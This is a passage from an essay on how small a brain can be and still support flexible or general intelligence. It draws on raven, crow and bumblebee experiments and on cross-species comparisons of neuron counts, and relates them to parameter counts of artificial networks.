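Here v is the learned value of doing B in S, and w is the learned value of S itself. S′ has an inborn value u′, which is high for food, and a learned value w′. The learning rate α sets how much each experience changes the learned values. Lind used a rate of 0.2 and gave the large food reward a value of 6. If the box starts with no learned value, it is worth 1.2 after the first reward and 2.16 after the second. Each time the stone leads to the box, part of the box's value passes to the stone. After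 enough trials, the stone is worth nearly 6 and the small piece of food is worth only 2, so the animal tends to take the stone.

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the raven experiments. They chose the stone less often than the real ravens, but their choices followed the same pattern, with a dip in the third experiment and nearly perfect scores in the fourth. First-trial success is consistent with this explanation because training had already made the useful objects valuable. The improvement in the fourth experiment is too, because the ravens could use the object right away and so got a reward after every correct choice. The simulation also reproduced the ravens' advantage over apes in an earlier study. The ravens had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless. A version without w, in which only immediate rewards count, failed.

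To rule out this explanation, a test needs several objects that the bird has learned to value, only one of which will be useful next time. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test. The team included researchers from both sides of the dispute and registered its study plan in advance. The crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practiced a fixed sequence with the tube alone, in which they saw the baited tube, chose from a tray five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that.

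In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser instead. The tray held all three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. A crow that simply preferred the most rewarding object should have taken the stick, which had earned the most food during practice. Four of the nine crows reached the test. They chose the right tool in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of 10 trials, where guessing among the five objects would give 2. The crows never took the apple or the ball, so they may have been choosing among only the three tools, but even then three of the four did better than chance.

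This result rules out a fixed preference for one tool, but Boeckle and colleagues can't exclude every form of associative learning. The crows had already learned which tool went with which apparatus, so a crow that remembered seeing the platform might pick the stone because it associated the two, without thinking about what would happen in ten minutes. The team proposes a further control in which the crow sees someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. If it still takes the matching tool, it is probably not planning.

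Lind's model also shows how little capacity the stone task needs. It stores at most 36 numbers for the task: a value for each of five behaviors toward each of six things, and a value for each thing itself. Its job is easier than a raven's because the stone and the box are already identified for it. Still, a raven's success on this test with more than a billion neurons puts no useful limit on how small a planner can be. Ravens are more informative about general intelligence because the same brain also recognizes objects, learns new rules and copes with unfamiliar problems.

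### Tools, nested sequences and walnuts

People once thought tool making was unique to humans, as Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026) note in *Development of cognition in corvids*. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists it among the accomplishments of corvids, and New Caledonian crows are the best-known example. But a crow that makes tools in the wild could be following an inborn routine, so its behavior with unfamiliar tools is better evidence of flexibility. Boeckle's crows learned to use stones, which nobody has seen New Caledonian crows do in the wild. They also used a hook in an unnatural way, dropping it into a slot instead of pulling food out with it.

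New Caledonian crows can also use one tool to reach a second, then use the second to reach food. Some researchers have interpreted this as reasoning by analogy. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* rejects that inference, because a bird could chain together actions it had learned separately. The crows made mistakes, so they did not fully understand what each task required. But they did not behave as if they had found the distant tools by accident or were probing at random. The paper leaves open whether the crows reasoned.

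In recent work, crows learned to peck brackets in a nested order, with one pair enclosing another, much as one clause can sit inside another in a sentence. This looked like recursion, the ability to apply a rule within itself. *Sequences and animal intelligence* describes a simpler explanation from the psychologists Rey and Fagot. In training, the last two symbols always had a border around them and the first never did, so the crows could learn not to start with a bordered symbol. They had also learned to follow an opening bracket with its partner. For the last peck, they only needed to avoid the symbols they had already used. These three habits are enough to produce the nested order, and the original procedure did not prevent the crows from learning them.

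In *Wild Carrion Crows Choose Walnuts Based on Visual and Weight Cues*, researchers offered wild crows pairs of walnuts. The ratio of the two weights best predicted which nut a crow took, though this might only mean that crows prefer whatever feels heavier in the beak. The researchers also used shells that looked intact but lacked their normal contents, so they were lighter than their size suggested. They think a crow that lifts one may compare its weight with the weight it expected from the shell's appearance, but they call the evidence preliminary.

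Many of these experiments involve very few birds. *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows* is based on two carrion crows. In *Can an old rook learn new tricks?*, a study of spoken commands, four of the seven rooks would not cooperate. Small samples seriously weaken claims about a whole species, but they matter less for an upper bound on scale, because a single crow that reliably solves a problem shows that a crow's brain is large enough to solve it.

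### What size is enough

The bird evidence shows that brain volume is a poor measure of scale. An ostrich has far more brain tissue than a crow but fewer association neurons, and chimpanzees do not clearly outperform ravens on most of the shared tests. Neuron counts are a better measure, but *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls them noisy predictors of cognition, particularly between distantly related animals. The sixfold difference in pallial neurons between ravens and chimpanzees is an example. Ravens show that about 1.2 billion pallial neurons, together with the neurons in the rest of the brain, can support the abilities in these experiments. The parrot brain with the most neurons in the 2016 count had just over 3 billion in total.

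Parameters correspond more closely to synapses than to neurons, and synapse counts for birds are scarce. *Connectomes*, a survey of wiring maps, includes only one bird map, which shows the fiber tracts between regions of the pigeon forebrain but not individual synapses. If a raven's pallial neurons have between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each, the total is between 1.2 and 12 trillion, or between a hundredth and a tenth as many as in the human cortex. The higher figure assumes about as many synapses per neuron as in the human cortex, and cells with short branches may well have fewer. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the lower total is close to the size of the largest language models.

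Ravens have no language, however, so nobody could give them most of the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI. The transfer in these experiments is also modest. Boeckle's crows applied a familiar waiting sequence to tools they already knew how to use, while Chollet's highest level requires success on tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* warns against using new findings about bird brains to deny the differences between human and animal abilities. A system on the scale of a raven's brain is large enough for flexible learning across several kinds of problem, but the bird experiments don't show how much more it would need for the full range of human abilities.

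## Bees: problem solving with about a million neurons

A bumblebee has around one million neurons, according to Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems*. A raven has more than a thousand times as many in its pallium alone. Still, bees learn fast, and in some experiments they seem to solve problems without being taught how. If bees could reason through unfamiliar problems in general, the upper bound that birds provide on the minimal scale of general intelligence would fall by a factor of about a thousand.

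### The bee brain

Most detailed counts come from honeybees, which are close relatives of bumblebees. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives 810,000 neurons for a honeybee worker, in a brain of about one cubic millimeter. About 430,000 of them are in the optic lobes, which process signals from the eyes. Most of the rest are in the mushroom bodies, the paired regions most closely tied to learning and memory. *Analysis of Synaptic Microcircuits in the Mushroom Bodies of the Honeybee* gives about 368,000 Kenyon cells, the neurons that make up the mushroom bodies. These figures would leave only 12,000 neurons for the rest of the brain, so at least one of them is probably inaccurate.

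A fruit fly has about 4,000 Kenyon cells, which make up at most 4 percent of its neurons and deal mainly with smell. In honeybees, Kenyon cells make up over 40 percent of neurons, and the mushroom bodies also receive visual signals and some taste signals. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* describes the mushroom bodies as a higher-order area that integrates the senses. In that respect they resemble the association areas of a bird's forebrain.

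Bee brains have even more densely packed neurons than bird brains. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) describes how a University of Arizona group adapted the detergent-based counting method to insects. One species of sweat bee had about 2 million neurons per milligram of brain, roughly ten times the density of a parrot's brain. The method gives only a count for the whole brain, because insect brains are too small to divide into regions before they are dissolved.

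### Rolling a ball under a flower

More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of reach of some chimpanzees and left boxes nearby. The chimpanzees stacked the boxes and climbed up. In June 2026, *Science* published a bumblebee version of this experiment by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues in Finland. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), which accompanies the study, describes the design.

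Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes two kinds of experience the bees had before the test. They first found sugar solution in a blue artificial flower on the floor, with a small foam ball nearby. Then the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees had to push it off to drink. For the test, the researchers moved the flower to the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. The arena was 3.2 centimeters high, so the bees had no room to fly but couldn't reach the ceiling from the floor. A bee was meant to roll the ball into the pit under the flower and climb onto the ball. Each bee had one trial of up to 15 minutes.

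About 75 percent of these bees succeeded. Loukola had expected 15 to 20 percent, according to Courthouse News' *Bumblebees display flexible problem-solving*. Bees that had encountered only the flower, or neither the flower nor the ball, did much worse. A few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink from there, a shortcut the team did not count as success.

Before the test, the bees had earned sugar by pushing the ball off the flower, although reports often call them untrained and Bhambore says, in University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, that they "had never been trained to roll the ball". Raihani, in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, suspects that their success depended on a learned link between moving the ball and getting food, since bees without that training never worked out the answer. Loukola's explanation is that bees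 avoid new objects until they learn that these are safe. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because no group got used to the ball without also earning sugar by moving it. Still, the learned link is only part of the solution, because the bees had learned to push the ball away from the flower and nobody had taught them to bring it there, as the test required.

Chance is another possible explanation. Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, so a bee might push the ball around until it happened to end up under the flower. The team therefore ran three more versions in which a bee could not see the flower from the ball's starting point.

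| Version | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flower in view | Roll the ball into the right one of four pits | About 75% succeeded |
| One barrier | Roll the ball through a small opening to the flower | 16 of 22 succeeded |
| Several barriers | Roll the ball through a series of compartments | No significant difference from the control group |
| Two hidden compartments | Roll the ball into the compartment with the flower | 23 of 30 succeeded |

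Scientific American gives 16 of 22 as the result for the whole study. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* and *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) both give that count for the version with one barrier, where a bee might still have glimpsed the flower as the ball neared the opening.

The bees could see less in the version with several barriers, and its result counts against the claim that they had a goal in mind. According to the data description, the control bees in this version had no flower in the arena. They moved the ball to the last compartment about as often as the bees that had a flower to reach. Unless the groups were too small to reveal a difference, much of this rolling was unrelated to the flower.

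The version with two compartments provides better evidence of a goal. Each of the 30 bees had already seen the flower above one of the compartments, and 23 got the ball into that compartment. If every bee had picked a side at random and stuck to it, 23 or more would have been right only about once in 400 repetitions of the experiment. But the bees could switch compartments. Seven of the 23 first rolled the ball into the wrong one, so only 16 of the 30 went straight to the right one. If the seven bees that failed also began on the wrong side, the first choices were split 16 to 14, which is consistent with guessing. Moving the ball out of the wrong compartment may itself be a sign that a bee had a goal, but a bee that kept rolling the ball for its own sake would also get it into the right compartment some of the time.

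Researchers outside the team were mostly impressed. James Nieh, a biologist at the University of California San Diego, told Prisco that bees do not normally move objects to make platforms, and that the experiment shows they can remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it. Lars Chittka, who studies bees at Queen Mary University of London, rated the bees' performance above that of Köhler's chimpanzees because some of the bees could not see their target at the start. The primatologist Cat Hobaiter says in Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* that the result challenges an assumption that bigger brains mean more powerful computation. Raihani finds the experiments with hidden flowers hard to dismiss, but doubts that bees can reason out a solution without the learned link.

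Bhambore and colleagues could not track the bees' gaze or posture, so they can't say when a bee "understood" the problem, if it did. They leave open how well bees grasp cause and effect. Bhambore next wants to find out whether bees can tell an object that would work from one that would not.

### A box that no bee opened alone

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees a problem that proved much harder. Sugar solution lay under a clear lid, which a bee could turn by pushing a red tab. A blue tab blocked the red one, so the bee first had to push the blue tab aside, for no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24. No bee opened a box, and only once did a bee push a blue tab all the way. In an earlier study, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box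 solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), some bees had opened a simpler box without help when it took only one push.

Even deliberate training was difficult. The bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. The researchers then had to withdraw that reward gradually and increase the one at the end, or the bees lost interest. Training took about two days per bee. Trained bees still often pushed against the blocked red tab before turning to the blue one.

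In the next stage, 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five learned to open the box, although they had never received a reward for the first step, and two of these later opened ten or more boxes alone. All five successful bees had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one unbroken movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned the task. Observers often walked close behind the demonstrator, so the successful ones may have learned a single route to the sugar rather than a two-step plan. With so few bees, the difference in success between the two techniques could also be due to chance.

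Bees can do more than repeat a demonstrator's movements. Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* describes an earlier experiment in which bees watched a demonstrator move the farthest of several balls to the center of an arena for a reward. The demonstrator had learned to do this when the closer balls were fixed in place. The observers moved the closest ball instead, and they also succeeded with a ball of a different color.

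A million neurons are enough to store and carry out the routine for opening the puzzle box, since five bees learned it from a demonstrator. Bees exploring by themselves did not find it in 24 days, but their failures are mainly evidence about how bees explore, rather than about what their brains can hold. Gwern noted that small artificial networks can also hold solutions they don't discover on their own.

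Bridges and colleagues found that bees were generally unwilling to do anything not directly linked to a reward, which also helps to explain the success with the ball. Moving the ball had brought Bhambore's bees a reward, whereas bees facing a closed box had never gained anything by moving the blue tab. Both results fit the idea that bees can put a rewarded action to a new use but seldom invent a new action.

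### Connected and broken strings

String-pulling experiments test more directly whether an animal understands why an action works. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024) placed two artificial flowers under a transparent table (*Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings ...*). A bee could bring one flower out by pulling its string. The other flower's string had a gap, so pulling it would not bring the flower out.

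Bees that had never pulled strings chose at random, with 10 of 21 going to the connected string first. After training with connected strings, bees in two experiments directed 76 and 79 percent of their pulls to the connected one. They kept a preference when the string's color changed, though in one group it fell to 61 percent. The preference disappeared when the researchers coiled the connected string, and 11 of 20 bees chose it first. Coiling changes how a string looks but not how well it works, so the bees may have relied on the string's appearance rather than an understanding of strings.

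In another experiment, the researchers trained bees without letting them see a string joined to a flower. Five of these ten bees chose the connected string first, and over the whole test the group pulled it less often than expected by chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that trained bees remember the lollipop shape of a flower on a string and pull whatever matches it. On this account, the bees combine image matching with associative learning, without understanding that the string is a means of getting the flower.

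Animals with hundreds of times as many neurons as a bee also struggle with the same test. Wen and colleagues note that dogs and cats fail it without training. New Caledonian crows showed no significant preference for the connected string when they could not see the food coming closer as they pulled. A bee's failure with strings is therefore poor evidence that a million neurons are too few for causal understanding.

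The choice of materials can also affect results. Chow (2022) tested buff-tailed bumblebees, the species in all of these experiments, on three variations of one standard test and showed that conclusions could be drastically inconsistent when the stimuli were not conspicuous or varied enough. A single version of one task is therefore weak evidence about what bees can or can't understand.

### Tasks that need only a few neurons

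Researchers can also look for a task's minimal scale by building a very small model that performs it. Bees can learn to tell displays apart by the number of items on them. In 2019, Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka showed that an artificial network of four neurons can estimate this number if it inspects the items one after another, as bees do. This makes the problem much easier, because the network only has to register each item as it passes and keep a running total, rather than take in the whole scene.

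*Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence ...* describes a simple model of bee vision. Its inputs imitate neurons that respond to the orientation of edges, with two types for each quarter of a pattern. These inputs connect to model Kenyon cells in 86 different combinations, and every connection has a fixed strength of +1 or −1. The work supports the idea that such simple detectors can produce what looks like complex generalization from one pattern to another.

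These models may show both that small circuits are powerful and that the tasks are easier than they look. A brain with a million neurons has room for a great many such circuits. But if four neurons can count, the minimal scale of counting is tiny, so a bee's ability to count is almost no evidence of what its other neurons can do. Lind's simulated raven, with its 36 stored numbers, raises the same problem for planning.

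The models also leave out most of what a bee does. People worked out the network's design in advance instead of having the network learn it, and the network does only one task. A bee has to learn what the display means, pick it out from its surroundings and fly to it, using the same brain that it uses to find its way home. A small network that solved the ball task after the same training as Bhambore's bees would be more informative, because it would show how little that solution requires.

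Specialized circuits help explain how insects manage with so few neurons. Wulfila Gronenberg, who led the Arizona group, told Stolte that a small insect may have only one or a few neurons for a particular function, where vertebrates have thousands. Fairy wasps have fewer than 10,000 neurons, yet they walk, fly, mate and find hosts for their eggs. Much of this behavior is probably inborn. More such circuits would let an animal do more things, but general intelligence also requires learning tasks for which the animal has no specialized circuit.

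### More copies of the same circuit

In *Current Biology* in 2009, Chittka and Jeremy Niven offered an explanation for why some animals have large brains if small circuits can do so much. According to Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, they argued that larger animals need more neurons partly because they have larger muscles to control. Chittka said that bigger brains often contain "an endless repetition of the same neural circuits", which may add detail to a remembered image or sound without adding complexity. He compared many large brains to bigger hard drives, not better processors. Chittka and Niven accept that some increases in brain size affect intelligent behavior.

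The elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons fit this argument well, but repeating the same circuits does not rule out new abilities. Large language models also consist of many copies of a few simple parts, and developers have made them far more capable largely by adding more copies and more training. The effect of extra circuits depends on how they are connected and what the system learns with them. Even extra memory alone could make an animal more intelligent, since it would have more to draw on when it meets something new.

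Loukola goes further than Chittka and Niven. He told Scientific American that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive abilities, and suggested that larger brains may serve larger bodies or longer memories. His experiments can't establish that neuron number and cognitive ability are uncorrelated across species, because they involve only one.

### How far a million neurons go

To turn the bee results into a bound on parameters, we need a synapse count. If we assume that a bee's neurons have 1,000 synapses each on average, its brain has about a billion. An artificial network with k billion parameters would be enough for whatever bees can do, where k is again the number of parameters needed to match one synapse. If k is 1, the network would be less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-3.

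The abilities covered by this bound are narrow. Bees quickly learn what predicts a reward, apply what they have learned to new colors and objects, and learn from another bee a routine they do not discover alone. The ball experiment probably shows that they can also use a familiar action for a new purpose, but the flower and the ball were both familiar, and only their arrangement was new. None of these experiments shows anything close to Chollet's highest level of generality, and no one has tested the same bees on a wide range of problems, as Pika and colleagues did with ravens.

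The bees therefore show that some flexible learning needs no more than about a million neurons, but they don't show this for general intelligence. Their failures don't set a lower bound either. A bee that ignores the blue tab may have enough neurons to learn to push it but no reason to, and a system of the same size with a different design might open the box on the first day.

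## Comparing species: does more brain bring broader ability?

One species can show only that its brain is large enough for what it does. Comparisons across many species show whether ability tends to increase with total brain size, brain size relative to the body or number of neurons, and which of these predicts ability best. A strong, steady trend would make it easier to judge how much brain a given level of ability usually takes.

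### Total size or relative size

Total size looks like a poor measure, because whales and elephants have larger brains than people. Dividing brain weight by body weight is no better. According to Mosaic's *Does Brain Size Matter?*, the brain makes up 2.7 percent of body weight in marmosets, which are small monkeys with no great reputation for intelligence, and 2.0 percent in humans. By the 1970s, Harry Jerison had proposed comparing each brain with the size expected for an animal of that weight. His encephalization quotient is

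EQ = E / (c × Pᵇ)

where E is brain weight, P is body weight, and c and b are constants fitted to many species. The idea is that running a body takes up part of the brain and only the surplus is available for thinking. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans an EQ of seven relative to other mammals and three relative to other primates.

Robert Deaner and his colleagues tested this idea on primates. To score general ability, they first combined published experiments of nine kinds in *Do some taxa have better domain general cognition than others* (2006). They grouped studies with similar procedures and animals, then used a statistical model to test whether some genera did consistently better. Genera differed in overall performance, but none was especially good at one particular kind of task.

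The next year, the team compared eight brain measures as predictors of that overall score. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that total brain size and total neocortex size were equally good predictors. Measures that corrected for body size, such as EQ, did not predict the score well. For example, capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas but do worse on tests.

The effects of brain size and body size are hard to separate in primates, however. *Whatever you want*, a critique of research on primate brain evolution, notes that body size alone accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in primates' brain size. Deaner accepted that some correction for body size is probably necessary, because without one it would be puzzling that men have larger brains than women but no consistent advantage in IQ. Relative brain size is also a better predictor in some other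 groups. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* describes a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving problems.

### A self-control test on 36 species

Deaner's team had to combine experiments from different laboratories. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes how Evan MacLean and colleagues instead gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, called A-not-B, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched the experimenter move it. Searching the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then switched to a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to keep using the open end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. Total brain volume was the best predictor of success, and social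 group size was a weak one.

The trend does not hold across all the animals in the sample. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, note that MacLean's team found a significant correlation with brain size in monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not in other mammals (p = 0.71). The sample included only a few rodents and carnivores, so it could have missed a weaker trend. In Dunbar and Shultz's own analysis, monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance on the A-not-B task, but the groups did not differ significantly on the cylinder task.

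The tasks may also measure different abilities. Dunbar and Shultz analyzed another dataset, in which seven primate species had taken five tests of self-control. The A-not-B task and a test of waiting for a larger reward formed one group. The other three tests formed a second group, which Dunbar and Shultz think measured an understanding of physical causes. Seven species are very few for this kind of analysis, so the grouping is tentative.

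Animals with much smaller brains can manage at least the simpler form of self-control. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, the birds matched apes at holding back an unproductive movement. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* reports similar success in guppies, whose brains are more than 100 times smaller than the smallest in MacLean's sample. A large brain may help a monkey with such tasks, but it is not necessary for them.

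Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the brain. If animals take part voluntarily, researchers may end up testing only the tamest and most motivated. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* recommends letting animals eat freely before the test to even out their hunger, and giving them time to get used to the apparatus. Experience matters too, since pheasants did better on the cylinder task after being rewarded for repeating one fixed movement. A species that is nervous, well fed or unused to handling objects could therefore score badly even if its brain is capable of the task.

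### Neurons and innovation in birds

In 2022, Daniel Sol and colleagues used observations from the wild, which don't depend on an animal's willingness to take part in a test. They drew on more than 4,400 reports of birds eating a new food or using a new feeding technique, published in 204 ornithology journals and covering 1960 to 2020. The team had neuron counts for 111 species, made with the detergent-based method. They excluded owls because people seldom see what owls do at night, leaving 99 species.

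Birds that live near people or attract many researchers will appear in more reports. Sol's team adjusted for the number of papers about each species, the size of its range, and whether it lives in cities, lives on islands or migrates.

Comparisons between species also have to allow for shared ancestry. Rooks, carrion crows and hooded crows all have many neurons and solve problems well, but they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. Treating them as three independent cases could count one evolutionary event three times. Sol's statistical model included the birds' family tree to account for similarities between close relatives. Dunbar and Shultz did not make this correction in their analysis of primates because earlier work on the same measures had found that ancestry made no difference.

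Species with more neurons innovated more, even after the team adjusted for body size. The relationship was stronger for new techniques than for new foods. The number of neurons in the pallium predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, which is less involved in cognition, and the cerebellum was in between. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, because density tends to fall as bird brains get larger, so the total number of neurons seems to matter more than their density.

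The study also helps explain why researchers disagree about total and relative brain size. Birds with many pallial neurons tend to have brains that are large by both measures. The greater adjutant, a stork, has one of the heaviest bird brains at about 34 grams, mainly because it is a large bird. After an adjustment for body size, it drops to around 300th out of 1,976 species.

Some of the correlation may reflect experience, because larger birds tend to live longer and have more time to learn. Innovation is also only one part of intelligence. Sol and colleagues cite a comparison of apes, corvids and pigeons in which neuron number poorly predicted how well the animals eventually performed, though it may predict how fast they learn and how readily they adapt a rule to a new situation.

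### Whether animals have a general factor

These comparisons would be stronger evidence about general intelligence if animals that did well on one kind of task also did well on others. Researchers look for a g factor within a species by giving many individuals the same varied tasks and correlating the scores for every pair of tasks. They then find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation. If every task contributes positively and the sum accounts for enough of the variation, they call it g. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives 30 percent as the usual threshold.

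That threshold is low for a short set of tests. If n tasks all correlate with each other at r, the first factor in the most common method accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five unrelated tasks, the first principal component explains 20 percent of the variance in scores, and an average correlation of only 0.125 is enough to reach 30 percent. In small samples, chance alone can raise this share.

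The best evidence for a general factor comes from mice. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* describes experiments by Louis Matzel's group in which one factor explained 38 to 43 percent of the variation in mice's performance across five learning tasks. This is close to the lower figures for humans, but by the formula it corresponds to an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.29. A mouse's score on one task would account for only about 5 to 8 percent of the variation in scores on another. Human test batteries often contain more tests, and in a battery of ten, a factor that explained 40 percent of the variation would require an average correlation of 0.33.

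*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of a general factor in dogs, nonhuman primates and some birds. But song sparrows' scores produced two factors, and pheasants' scores on nine tasks produced no single factor. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed much of this evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence*. In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) objected to inferring general intelligence from positive correlations between tasks and to ranking species by cognitive ability. Hunger, boldness or attention could raise an animal's score on every task and produce positive correlations without any general ability to reason.

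Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, warn that misapplying these methods can produce spurious results. Their meta-analysis of 555 correlations between cognitive measures found an average of 0.185, which they consider weak support for general intelligence in animals. Five tasks with that average correlation would still produce a first factor explaining about 35 percent of the variance, enough to pass the usual threshold.

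A weak g factor makes it risky to infer from one good test result that a species is generally intelligent. A weak g does not show that animals have a narrow range of abilities, because g is a feature of a population and not of an individual, as *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also stresses. Deaner's overall scores compare species, not individuals, so they could reflect a real difference in breadth even if g is weak within each species.

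### Elephants and whales

Counting cortical neurons instead of weighing brains removes the puzzle of the elephant, but creates a new one for whales.

| Animal | Neurons in cortex or pallium (billions) |
|---|---|
| Raven | 1.2 |
| African elephant | Less than 6 |
| Chimpanzee | 7.4 |
| Human | 16 |
| Pilot whale | 37 |

The whale figure that Werbos and Wack (2026) cite in *Beyond scaling* comes from stereology, which counts cells in sampled slices, while the human figure comes from the detergent-based method. Stereology gives about 20 billion neurons for the human neocortex, so using the same method for both species reduces the whale's advantage, but the whale still has nearly twice as many.

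One possible explanation is that whales use more of their brain to run their bodies, which *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* says of elephants too. Another is that their neurons do less because of how they are connected. Whale cortex lacks layer IV, which receives most of the incoming sensory signals in land mammals, and some of its cells are upside down. Or whales may be more intelligent than people realize. Researchers can't easily give a pilot whale the tests they give to apes, and Werbos and Wack note that nobody has recorded activity inside a cetacean brain during complex behavior.

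Whales therefore make it hard to infer intelligence directly from a neuron count, but they do not show that neurons are unimportant. An animal can have plenty of brain capacity and still lack the right connections, the right experience, or hands to make tools with.

### From ape to human: size or architecture

In primates, the number of neurons grows in direct proportion to brain weight, as Lefebvre (2012) summarizes. Herculano-Houzel's group found that the human brain has about as many neurons as this rule predicts for a primate brain of its size, and therefore described it as a scaled-up primate brain. It weighs about 1,400 grams, roughly three and a half times as much as a chimpanzee's.

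This finding fits the view that people became more intelligent mainly because their brains grew. Schoenemann (2010), in *The Meaning of Brain Size*, argues that total brain size mattered in human evolution and that considering only size relative to the body was a mistake. *Brain-AI convergence* adds an argument based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a larger artificial network is more likely to start with a small subnetwork well suited to learning a complex task. After training, a small part of the network produces most of its performance. If brains work similarly, their size may reflect the capacity needed to learn an ability, which could be far more than the capacity needed to use it.

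Brain size alone is a less convincing explanation for the gap in ability between apes and people when we count cortical neurons. People have only about twice as many as chimpanzees, and some counts from human brains also differ twofold. If those differences are real, doubling the cortical neurons in a human brain does not produce anything like the gap between apes and people. Defenders of the size view could reply that some abilities appear only above a threshold, or that a modest advantage grows over generations as people pass on what they learn.

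Human brains also grew unevenly. *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* reports that areas 44 and 45, which are involved in language, are 6.6 and 6.0 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees on the left side. That is nearly twice the increase in the brain as a whole. This evidence fits a mixture of the two views, because extra growth in particular areas is still an increase in size.

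Werbos and Wack make the strongest claim that brain architecture matters. They divide mammals into four levels (rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans) and argue that no lineage moved up a level by adding more of the same brain tissue. In their account, rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates can also learn by watching others because they have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. Humans can act out past experiences for others to learn from, which led to language.

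Part of their argument is about how much wiring larger brains need. White matter, the wiring under the cortex, grows faster than the gray matter it connects. Across 59 mammal species, its volume rises as gray matter volume to the power 1.23, so doubling the gray matter multiplies the white matter by about 2.3. Relative to the number of neurons, the exponent is 2.01 in rodents and 1.08 in primates, so doubling the neurons would multiply a rodent's white matter by about four but a primate's by only 2.1. The increase is smaller in primates because the fraction of their neurons with long-range connections falls as the brain grows. Human neurons also have fewer of certain ion channels than their size predicts, and Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy this saves may support more long-range wiring.

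The wiring data show that design affects how efficiently a brain can grow, but they don't show that each higher level of intelligence requires a new design. Bumblebees can learn to open a puzzle box after foraging alongside a trained bee, so at least some learning from others doesn't require a primate architecture. Werbos and Wack describe most current AI as copying the rodent architecture. If that is correct, language models that write programs and prove theorems are evidence against their view, because developers reached those abilities largely by scaling up that design and its training data. Werbos and Wack do recognize that what a brain learns is important, noting that average IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the 20th century although human brains did not change biologically.

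The dispute matters for minimal scale because, if architecture made most of the difference, a chimpanzee-sized brain with a human design could in principle support much of human intelligence. If size made most of the difference, such a brain could not, at least with neurons wired in anything like the primate way.

### Small-brained fossil humans

*Homo floresiensis* might be an example of such a brain. In 2003, archaeologists found the first skeleton in Liang Bua, a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores. It belonged to an adult about a meter tall, with a brain of a little over 400 cubic centimeters, about the size of a chimpanzee's. At the human density of 60 million neurons per gram, it would have had roughly 25 billion neurons. Some researchers argued that the skeleton was a modern human with a growth disorder, but most now accept that it belonged to a separate species.

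The same cave contained stone tools and the bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants. The discoverers concluded that these small people made tools, hunted and used fire. Toolmaking is the best supported claim, since many of the tools come from layers older than the known arrival of modern humans on the island. Cut marks on bones show that someone butchered the animals, but not necessarily that they hunted them. Later researchers attributed the clearest traces of fire to modern humans, who used the cave afterward.

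The behavior of *Homo naledi*, a South African species with a brain of roughly 500 cubic centimeters, is even more contentious. Lee Berger's team argues that these people buried their dead deep in a cave, while critics say the evidence does not rule out natural processes.

If *Homo floresiensis* made the Liang Bua tools, a brain of about 25 billion neurons was enough for regular stone toolmaking. The tools don't show whether their makers could speak, and a skull preserves the outer shape of a brain but almost nothing of its wiring. These fossils fit the view that architecture mattered more than size, but they can't confirm it without better evidence of what the species could do.

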